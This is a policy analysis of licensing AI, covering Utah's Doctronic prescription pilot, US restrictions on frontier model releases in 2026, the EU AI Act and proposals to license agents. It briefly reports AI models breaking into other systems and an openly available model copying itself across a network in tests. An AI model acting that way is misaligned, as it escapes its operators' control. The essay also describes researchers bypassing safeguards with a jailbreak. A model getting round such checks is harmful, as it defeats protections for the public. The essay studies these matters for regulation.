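| Before treating patients | State and outside clinicians review the company's plan | At least the median human score on all three US medical licensing exams, plus any relevant specialty exams |
| Supervised period | 250 prescriptions per drug group, reviewed before issue | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing the cases |
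| Permitted work afterwards | Renewing listed drugs | Defined tasks in one setting, for example taking histories but not prescribing alone |
| Duration | 12 months, then possible extensions | One or two years, then renewal |
| Who decides | State AI office and licensing division | A new federal office, funded by developers' fees |

The licence would require more evidence of general medical knowledge. Doctronic's main evidence before launch was a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. The study did not test renewals of long-term drugs, but an exam would not have tested them either. An exam also would not help a system that lacks a patient's latest blood test.

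Bergman also wants the hospital or clinic that uses an AI system to test it on its own patients, because a vendor's good results may not carry over. Doctronic deals with patients directly, so no clinic can do this, and the state's independent review has to replace that testing. A single federal standard would spare companies from differing state rules, but Congress would have to pass it. Utah is considering its own version, in which the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training and the state would monitor a "digital residency".

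### What 250 reviewed cases can show

Reviewing a fixed number of cases is a good way to detect common mistakes, such as misread labels or missed drug interactions. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error imply, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1.2%. The table gives the chance that an error of a given frequency appears at least once during review.

| Frequency of the error | In 250 cases | In 1,250 cases |
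|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 12% |

A service issuing 100,000 renewals a year would make the rarest of these errors about ten times, and the reviewers would probably never have seen it. The drug groups can also be broad. The agreement classes about 40 drugs as cardiovascular, so if the office groups drugs by those classes, 250 renewals would average about six per drug.

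The figures in the table assume independent cases and an unchanging system. Pavelle has said that many patients return at once for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer people. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found it overcautious. Physicians would then have reviewed a more cautious system than the one that later acted alone. The agreement does not restart the count after such a change, but it should, at least when the change makes approval easier.

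Some errors would go undetected even if physicians reviewed many more cases. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail and no test result is available, the system and the reviewing physician will probably both approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement. The office could test for this by having physicians obtain full records and recent blood tests for a random sample of patients, then checking how often the decision changes.

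Detecting harm that develops slowly requires a longer trial. A patient on an unsuitable dose may fall ill months after the renewal, and the hospital that treats them may never contact Doctronic. The office could follow the first patients through hospital and insurance records for a year before allowing phase three. Tracking genuine patients also reveals little about deliberate misuse, so the office should repeat the outside attack tests before each step-up and after major software changes.

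## Government limits on frontier model releases in 2026

Utah's public agreement with Doctronic lists the drugs, the review phases and the grounds for ending the pilot. The federal government had no such document when it intervened in the release of frontier models in June 2026. It made the AI company Anthropic cut off foreign users of its two newest models, so the company had to withdraw them altogether. Two weeks later, the government persuaded OpenAI to offer a new model to only about 20 companies. Both limits ended within three weeks, and the government never published the standard the models had met.

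### Anthropic limits its own model

The first limit was voluntary. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to release to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

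Anthropic chose to release Mythos as a limited preview to a small group of selected users. Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements, which roughly quadrupled the number of organisations with access (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, but Anthropic had not named a result that would trigger the expansion.

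The partners' experience proved that the model was useful for defence, but it showed little about a public release, because companies protecting their own software have no reason to misuse the model. Australia's restricted banks had a similar problem when they could take deposits only from people they knew.

The number of organisations was also a poor measure of exposure. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million of free use. At its later price of $125 per million output tokens (fragments of words), that would buy 800 billion tokens, or roughly 600 billion words. But the main danger was that a hostile user would gain access, and one such user could do more harm than a hundred careful ones. The choice of partners therefore mattered more than their number, so the preview resembled an operating limit more than a cap.

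### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on the day Anthropic expanded the preview. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", and a draft had called for 90 days of government access to new models before release. The final order called for no more than 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

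The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners.

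Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This prevents officials from using the section to create a licence, but section 5(a) preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's decision could not rely on the order in court.

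### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5, which was open to the public, used the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of this kind, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It later said that its own staff, outside firms and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

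On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

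Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown soon after midnight, about seven hours after the letter arrived. A developer can easily stop a model that runs on computers it controls, unlike one that users can download, but stopping it for only some users was much harder. Waymo could leave the freeways and keep driving on city streets because its cars can detect which road they are on. A permit for an AI service would similarly have to require that the operator can cut off access by customer, country or type of task, or a restriction could turn into a suspension.

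#### Was the restriction justified?

The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government had not published evidence against it.

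In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected more broadly that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to everyone, stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument against treating such a jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal, but a weaker one against a short pause while officials find out whether the jailbreak is narrow.

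The legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used either to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

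Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the department regularly sends private letters of this type to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. It also notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it went beyond the law.

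#### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed unavailable, though it had the stronger safeguards. This makes sense if the government worried mainly about who could use the models, because Anthropic had vetted the Mythos users, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

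The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new ones extraordinarily strong. That supports the decision to lift the controls but makes it harder to see why the department imposed them.

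Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick announced the withdrawal after what he called an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The department did not publish a threshold for those risks. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick also explained the withdrawal by saying the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a term that could cover far more than hacking.

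Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for official tests. A permit could impose the same duties on every developer. Anthropic made these promises while its main product was off the market or had only just returned.

The most useful idea to come out of the dispute may be a scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

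- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

An agreed scale would let a regulator state in advance which jailbreaks justify a warning, a restriction or a suspension. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique is accurate, the technique would score very low on the first criterion. But the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it, so a regulator should set the thresholds.

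### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. This request was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

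The preview began the next day with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limit covered all three versions of the model, including Luna, which was built for speed and low cost. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. It had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer.

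OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a general release, but wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the delay kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems and others.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" after tests by CAISI and meetings with the company. OpenAI released GPT 5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

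The official was right that no published rule required OpenAI to wait. But the government had just forced a rival's models off the market, so ignoring a request from the same officials would have been reckless. Cruise was in a similar position in 2023, when California's DMV asked it to halve its fleet, though the DMV had clear legal power to back its request.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*), so the next developer can't learn from GPT-5.6 what the government expects. Thirteen days of use by 20 approved companies was also unlikely to reveal how criminals would misuse the model. CAISI's tests were better evidence, and they did not depend on the preview, though it gave CAISI more time to run them.

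### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration then showed the framework to invited companies but did not publish it. According to The Next Web, the tests and the threshold for covered models are classified, but the framework itself is not. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what the public did not know, including which models the framework covers.

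What the public does know comes mainly from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported these features:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" clearly.
- Models that anyone can download are exempt.
- The government reviews a model for 30 days before release, in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it.
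- Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

Companies were also asked to submit versions close to the finished product. This makes the test more relevant but leaves less time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch.

Smaller companies had good reason to object. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which trusted partners would receive early access. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The three largest developers had seen the rules in draft, but a start-up that can't tell whether its next model is covered can't plan for a month's delay.

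On 29 September six companies signed a separate accord with the president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Companies should also prevent their models from breaking into other systems, as models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done during tests. These are sensible conditions for a permit, but the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

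Anthropic also kept its own limits, first releasing Mythos 5.1, a later version of the model, only to a small set of vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. In October it widened access to qualifying security professionals, who can apply for whichever of three tiers suits their work. All three include Mythos 5.1.

### What a permit would have settled

The table sets each limit against the main parts of a capped permit.

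| | Mythos Preview, from April | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | GPT-5.6, June–July | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | No foreign nationals without a licence, so in practice no users | About 20 companies | No public release during a 30-day review |
| Who chose the users | Anthropic | The Commerce Department approved partners for Mythos 5 | The government approved each company | Developers and officials choose partners together |
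| Evidence for lifting the limit | Anthropic's own judgement | New classifier, CAISI tests and promises from Anthropic | CAISI tests and undisclosed changes | Unpublished |
| Appeal | None | Licence application or lawsuit | None, since the limit was a request | None in the June order |

The only numerical caps were on the number of organisations with access. None limited how many people in an organisation could use the model, how many tasks they could run, or whether they could connect it to agents that act on their own. An approved bank could have run 10,000 copies. Capping only the number of organisations may be acceptable for a model whose main danger is misuse by outsiders, but it would do little to contain an agent that fails by itself.

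The right of appeal was weakest for the harshest restriction. Anthropic could apply for licences, but it could not file individual applications for hundreds of millions of users. A court case would also have taken longer than the 18 days the controls lasted. When California's DMV suspends a robotaxi company immediately, it must hold a hearing within 21 days, and even that would have been too slow here. An emergency power over AI models would need a review within days.

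### Is it a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute in Washington, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's limits on frontier models amount to licensing. It points out that the government now decides which standards new models must meet, who may use them early and when companies may release them. The government took on this role without a statute from Congress and mostly in secret. The Center regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which makes the later cooperation voluntary in name only.

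The Center mainly worries about abuse. An administration could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other, or delay a company's model while approving a competitor's. The Center doesn't claim that either has happened, but the public would have trouble detecting such favouritism because it doesn't know who the trusted partners are or how officials choose them.

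The administration answers that nobody needs its permission. A stronger defence is that officials had a report that people could bypass the safeguards on a model with dangerous abilities, and Congress had given them no power designed for that situation. Mayer Brown wrote that the reported abilities gave the government's concern a factual basis, and that the department used the tools it had. Even the Center accepts that another administration might have acted the same way. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an early licensing proposal, Smith (2024) suggested that speed might be a regulator's most important quality. The government was quick. Anthropic's controls ended after 18 days and OpenAI's preview after 13, whereas California's regulators took 198 days to approve Waymo's last expansion.

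Some secrecy is also reasonable. Published details of a jailbreak would help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them. Neither reason justifies hiding which office decides, how long a review may last, what kinds of evidence count or how a company can appeal. Utah and California publish most of this information for their own permits.

The Center's description fits June and early July well, when two companies could not release their models as they wished until officials were satisfied. The framework that followed is harder to judge. Its 30-day review would be a notice period if it ends automatically, but a licence if it continues until officials agree. The June order says "up to 30 days", which suggests a notice period, but it does not say what happens if the tests find a serious danger near the end of the review.

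The Commerce Department could remove part of the uncertainty without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests it publish an export control naming the technical features that concern it, so every developer knows the threshold. That would be fairer than private letters, but an export control is still an awkward way to control a model's use inside the United States.

### The European Union's power to restrict models

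The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, the day after the American framework was due. According to Compliance Hub, it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million.

Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If a provider breaks the rules, or an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to correct the problem. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. If Anthropic had made its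 June promises under this procedure, the public would have known which of them were enforceable.

The Act also requires the Commission to state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but the Act does not require a permit before release. A provider that meets its obligations, such as documentation and risk assessment, can offer a new model to everyone in Europe on the first day. The Act therefore sets no starting cap and no steps for raising it. It would have given Anthropic a clearer way to contest the June restriction, but it would not have provided the gradual release that Anthropic chose for Mythos.

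### The bills in Congress

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The administration would have to disclose each restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. The Center describes two recently introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

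The events of June suggest that any such law should make each emergency restriction expire after a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, unless officials publish a reason to extend it. It should require officials to compare the model with others already on the market, since withdrawing one product achieves little if several others can do the same thing. It should also let officials restrict particular users or abilities before shutting down a whole model, and require developers to build the controls that make this possible.

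## Proposals to license AI agents, and a sample permit

In June 2026, the American government restricted who could use certain frontier models, but its limits did not distinguish between a person asking a model a question and an agent spending a customer's money. Several researchers have proposed limits for agents themselves, but they disagree about what a regulator should control. Their suggestions include the number of steps an agent takes alone, how independently it behaves, each place where a company deploys it, and the computing it uses. Most of these proposals have not been put into practice.

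### A limit on steps

Osogami's limit on consecutive actions without a human could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to another company's software, and not the agent's internal reasoning. An applicant would file a list of the actions the agent may take alone, the longest permitted run of actions and how the company counts it, and evidence that shorter runs were safe. An agent that controls machinery would have a different limit from one that mostly produces text and images.

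Counting actions avoids a problem with rules such as the EU AI Act, which uses the computing spent on training a model as a sign of danger. Osogami points out that agents gain much of their ability from reasoning while they work. The computing used for that reasoning is hard to measure because agents can store results for later or divide a problem among many copies.

In the simplest version, the limit would rise by one action at a time. Going from 50 to 1,000 actions would then take 950 approvals, or more than two and a half years at one a day. Doubling the limit each time would take five approvals, but a clean record at 500 actions is weaker evidence about how an agent will behave at 1,000 than at 501. Osogami intends the scheme to slow the spread of autonomous agents.

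The main weakness is the definition of an action. A company could count "run this program" as one action even if the program changes thousands of records. Osogami answers that an agent is not ready for release if its list of actions is too open-ended to check. This standard would probably exclude agents that write and run their own code, which are among the most useful.

Osogami also suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit. That leaves enforcement to the software being regulated, so a counter at the point where actions leave the company would be safer. For agents that work together, a central controller could count the group's actions, but Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance. A human check doesn't guarantee much either, as a Citigroup trader showed in 2022 by overriding hundreds of warnings. Osogami reports no trial of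 the scheme.

### A ceiling on measured "agency"

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would limit a trait of the model, its agency, instead of its actions. They divide agency into three parts: how rigidly a system holds to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking a human, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They treat these as separate from intelligence, so a very capable model could have low agency.

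The method relies on the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise the pattern in these numbers that accompanies a given trait. Chen and colleagues had already trained probes to detect a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social class, and could change the estimate by shifting the numbers in the matching direction. Boddy and Joseph would train similar probes on multi-step tasks. One probe would measure the agent's persistence, for example, and a controller would adjust the model until the measurement matched a target between −1 and 1.

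A regulator could then set a maximum for each kind of work. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might have low independence but high persistence, while a research assistant might have more independence. They also propose absolute ceilings above which nobody could develop or release an agent, and insurance premiums that rise with the measured level.

The proposal's main attraction is that a reading of internal activity should be harder to fool than a check of what the agent writes. But nobody has shown that such probes measure agency reliably, and Boddy and Joseph say their approach still needs empirical validation. A probe would also miss independence that comes from software around the model, such as a program that restarts the agent whenever it stops before finishing. Anyone who downloads a model could turn the setting back up. The idea is a reasonable research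 project, but it is far too early to write a legal limit in these units.

### Authorising each deployment

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Daniel Saparning proposes licensing deployments. A deployment is one model with particular data, permitted actions, human supervision and shutdown controls, used for one purpose in one jurisdiction. A hospital could therefore be allowed to use a model to sort patients by urgency but not to prescribe.

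Each deployment would receive five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. Every score would have to meet a threshold, so excellent records could not make up for a missing stop control. In safety-critical work, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to meet the threshold. A successful applicant would receive a signed digital certificate with an expiry date, which customers and insurers could check and the issuer could suspend or revoke. Saparning expects insurers to do most of the enforcement by refusing to cover uncertified systems.

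The scores are the weak point. The rule approves systems with high scores, but Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm and the third-party score as the size of the effects. Read literally, the rule favours more dangerous systems. The scale is presumably reversed for these two scores, but Saparning gives no formula for turning evidence into any of the five scores. The digital signatures would also do less than promised, since they can reveal that a document was altered after filing but not that it was false from the start. The paper reports no trial of the proposal.

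In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes letting an agent's permissions shrink and recover while it works, within a ceiling that its user or organisation sets. The method checks separately whether a piece of evidence is genuine and up to date, and whether it applies to present conditions. If a trading agent passed its tests in calm markets, for example, the result would still be genuine after a crash, but it would no longer support letting the agent trade alone. The control system might then limit the agent to simulated trades under $1,000 that a person approves, even though nobody has changed the agent.

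Each change in permissions also produces a new version number. If the system approved an order under version 41 and the order is still waiting when version 42 takes effect, the final check rejects it.

Shajari tested this with one trading prototype connected to a simulated broker. The prototype cut and restored permissions as the evidence changed, and it rejected outdated orders. The tests did not cover raising an agent's limits in stages as its record lengthens, or agents that learn as they work. The method also depends on someone choosing the right conditions to monitor. A market crash is easy to detect, but a new kind of fraud may not be. If the monitoring works, the restriction could take effect within seconds, whereas California's DMV took six days to bar Waymo from the freeways after the first incident in November 2026.

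### Registering agents and their owners

A regulator that wants to restrict an agent first has to know whose it is. Hadfield compares agents with companies, which must register an address where anyone can serve legal papers. A shop that receives a bad order from an agent would need the same information to sue. If the law later let agents own property and sign contracts themselves, a register of agents would also have to record their assets.

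Hadfield proposes a separate register for frontier models. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large a model is, what data they used, how they tested it and what they know about its dangers. They would not have to pass any test. Business customers would have to check a model's registration, perhaps at every use. The government could then cut off a model, even one from a foreign developer, as it could an agent.

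In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose linking an agent's registration to controls on its conduct. Every agent would belong to an identified person or company, and its mandate would exist both as a legal document and as rules that software can apply. Before each significant act, a program attached to the agent would check the act against the mandate, then allow it, refuse it or refer it to a human. The EU already requires providers to register many high-risk AI systems in a database, but Blycha and colleagues note that this registration does not control what a system does.

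They also describe two related designs. Kevin Werbach's has three levels of registration, and the highest requires the owner to post a bond. Avishka Wickramaratna's gives each agent a set of permissions that includes spending limits, the kinds of asset it may deal in and an expiry date. This is close to a capped permit, except that the owner could choose the limits.

A register of agents protects only people who check it. Blycha and colleagues expect registration to reduce harm in proportion to the share of agents registered, so they want it to begin before unregistered agents become common. They cite a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to every computer in an eight-machine network in four of five trials. A register would not stop such a program from breaking into a computer, but it could stop the program from buying more computing power if sellers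 refused unregistered customers. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

### Licences built into chips

Another approach would enforce the limit in hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes AI chips that need a digital licence to run at full speed. Each licence would cover a set amount of computing, which a meter on the chip would track, perhaps by counting clock cycles. When the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner obtained another licence.

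To prevent forgery, the issuer would sign each licence with a secret key, and the chip would check the signature. Each licence would carry the number of one chip, so an owner could not copy it to other chips, and its own serial number, so the same chip could not use it twice. Intel already sells chips with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence, but O'Gara and colleagues say research on licences for controlling AI is at an early stage.

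Tampering is the main technical problem, because the owner physically holds the chip and may have a strong reason to disable the meter. Bank cards and phones face similar attacks, but a company or government that wants to train a forbidden model could spend far more on breaking a chip than a thief would on a card.

A further difficulty with agents is that the meter measures only the amount of computing, not its purpose, so the same allowance could run an agent that drafts letters or one that empties bank accounts. A chip licence could cap a data centre's total activity, or stop it altogether if the regulator refused to renew, but it could not enforce a limit on an agent's purchases or confine it to certain tasks.

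### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for frontier AI should apply mainly to the companies that develop it. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They leave open what such a company would have to do.

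They argue in part that models are poor targets for regulation. SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Osogami also considers such thresholds insufficient on their own and would add the limit on consecutive actions.

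Rules based on how AI is used can cover too much. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required a business that advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. A permit for agents could have the same problem if it covered every system that influences a decision. A permit for agents that spend other people's money would be much easier to define.

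Company rules also cover dangers that a deployment permit does not. A developer might let a rival steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or use a powerful model internally without releasing it. None of these involves a customer or a public service, so no permit for a public service would apply.

But the spending threshold leaves out small firms, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count as an advantage. A start-up with a budget of $5 million could build a shopping agent on someone else's model and sell it to a million households. Supervision of the model's developer might not catch the start-up's own mistakes. Company rules therefore suit the handful of firms that build frontier models, but permits are a better fit for the many firms that use agents in risky jobs.

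Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if discovering a dangerous property brings a model under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Permits have a similar flaw, because a holder that loses part of its permission for every error it finds will be tempted to search less carefully. Someone other than the holder should therefore look for errors.

### Is a licence the right tool?

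#### Protection for incumbents

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replied that licences mainly benefit those who already hold them. The FCC has issued more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Broadcasters originally accepted duties in return for theirs, such as promoting a diversity of voices. Over the years the industry persuaded regulators to weaken or drop many of those duties, but the licences remained valuable because they kept competitors out.

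The comparison is weaker for capped permits than for radio. A radio licence has to exclude others because two stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same place, but any number of companies could hold a permit for shopping agents, just as Cruise and Waymo gained the same permissions in the same vote. Utah's permits for medical AI went to Doctronic, Legion Health and Nolla Health rather than to the largest AI developers.

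The cost of applying is a more serious concern. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over millions of customers, and may help write the standards. Saparning presents this as an attraction of deployment certificates, predicting that whoever runs the system will gain "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents". Several competing certifiers and a public standard would reduce that danger. The requirements could also grow with the cap, so that a company with 50 customers files a few pages and one with five million pays for a full audit.

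The Brookings article raises a stronger objection, which is that models anyone can download are spreading, and a licence for large models does not stop someone from modifying a free one at home. It compares these models to pirate radio stations, one of which the FCC found running from a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Hadfield's register would partly address this, because a payment firm could refuse an unregistered agent whichever model it ran on. But this would only work for agents that need to buy something, so it would not stop one that only sends threatening messages.

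In the article, the former chairman still calls for oversight by a new agency, with standards that apply to every provider, large or small, and that address what a product does instead of how engineers build it. For example, the FCC tested the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo for radio interference without telling the maker how to design it. A capped permit with a maximum error rate would be this kind of standard.

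#### Does the state know enough?

Officials know much less about AI models than the companies that build them. Hadfield explains that earlier regulators could buy a car and crash it, or rely on published chemistry. The methods behind the leading models are trade secrets, and universities can't afford to build a comparable model. Someone testing a chatbot from outside also can't see how often real users ask a given question, or whether the company has since changed the model.

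Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market of private regulators. The government would set an outcome, such as an accident rate below that of human drivers, and license several firms to work out the technical rules that achieve it. Each AI company would have to choose one of these firms and follow its rules. Companies would prefer a lenient regulator, so the government would have to keep checking the firms' results and revoke the licences of those that fell short. Officials would still need expertise, but they would judge a few regulators instead of every model.

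The expertise needed also depends on the question. Judging whether a new model could help someone build a weapon takes rare specialists and perhaps secret information, while a receipt and the customer's instructions are enough to check whether a shopping agent bought the right kettle. The lack of expertise is therefore a strong argument against licensing all AI, but a much weaker one against permits for narrow tasks whose results people can check.

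#### Drug approval as a precedent

Saparning cites drug approval and aircraft certification as models for AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan think drug approval fits badly. The drug development process changes little from year to year, and a pill does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but an AI service changes with each update, and an attacker may find a new way to misuse it overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider banks a better comparison, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky at any time.

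Hadfield adds that drug developers can draw on established science about which risks to look for and how to run a trial. AI testers have no equivalent, and their methods keep changing with the models. A trial of a general-purpose agent would have no obvious endpoint, since nobody could list everything the agent might do.

Drug trials are still a good precedent for the early stages, as London and Danks argued for driverless cars. An agent with one measurable job can also start small and expand only on good results, and Utah has copied parts of this procedure for prescription renewals. Final drug approval is a bad precedent because, although regulators monitor drugs afterward, an agent needs a new review whenever its model changes. A permit that never expired would remain valid even after the tested version had been replaced.

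### A sample permit for a shopping agent

Suppose a company offers an agent that buys household goods for customers. The customer describes what they want, and the agent compares shops, chooses and pays. A session is one copy of the agent working for one customer. The numbers in the sample permit are illustrative.

| Term | Limit | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions at once | 5,000 | Model provider or cloud host |
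| Size of one purchase | $200 | Payment firm |
| All purchases in any 24 hours | $250,000 | Payment firm |
| Subscriptions and other repeat payments | None | Payment firm |
| Bond for refunds | $250,000 | Regulator |
| Length of the permit | One year | Regulator |

The permit bans subscriptions because a $15 monthly charge would stay within the purchase limit each time but cost $180 over a year. The bond is adapted from Werbach's design and is large enough to refund a full day's purchases if all of them are wrong.

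#### Which cap binds

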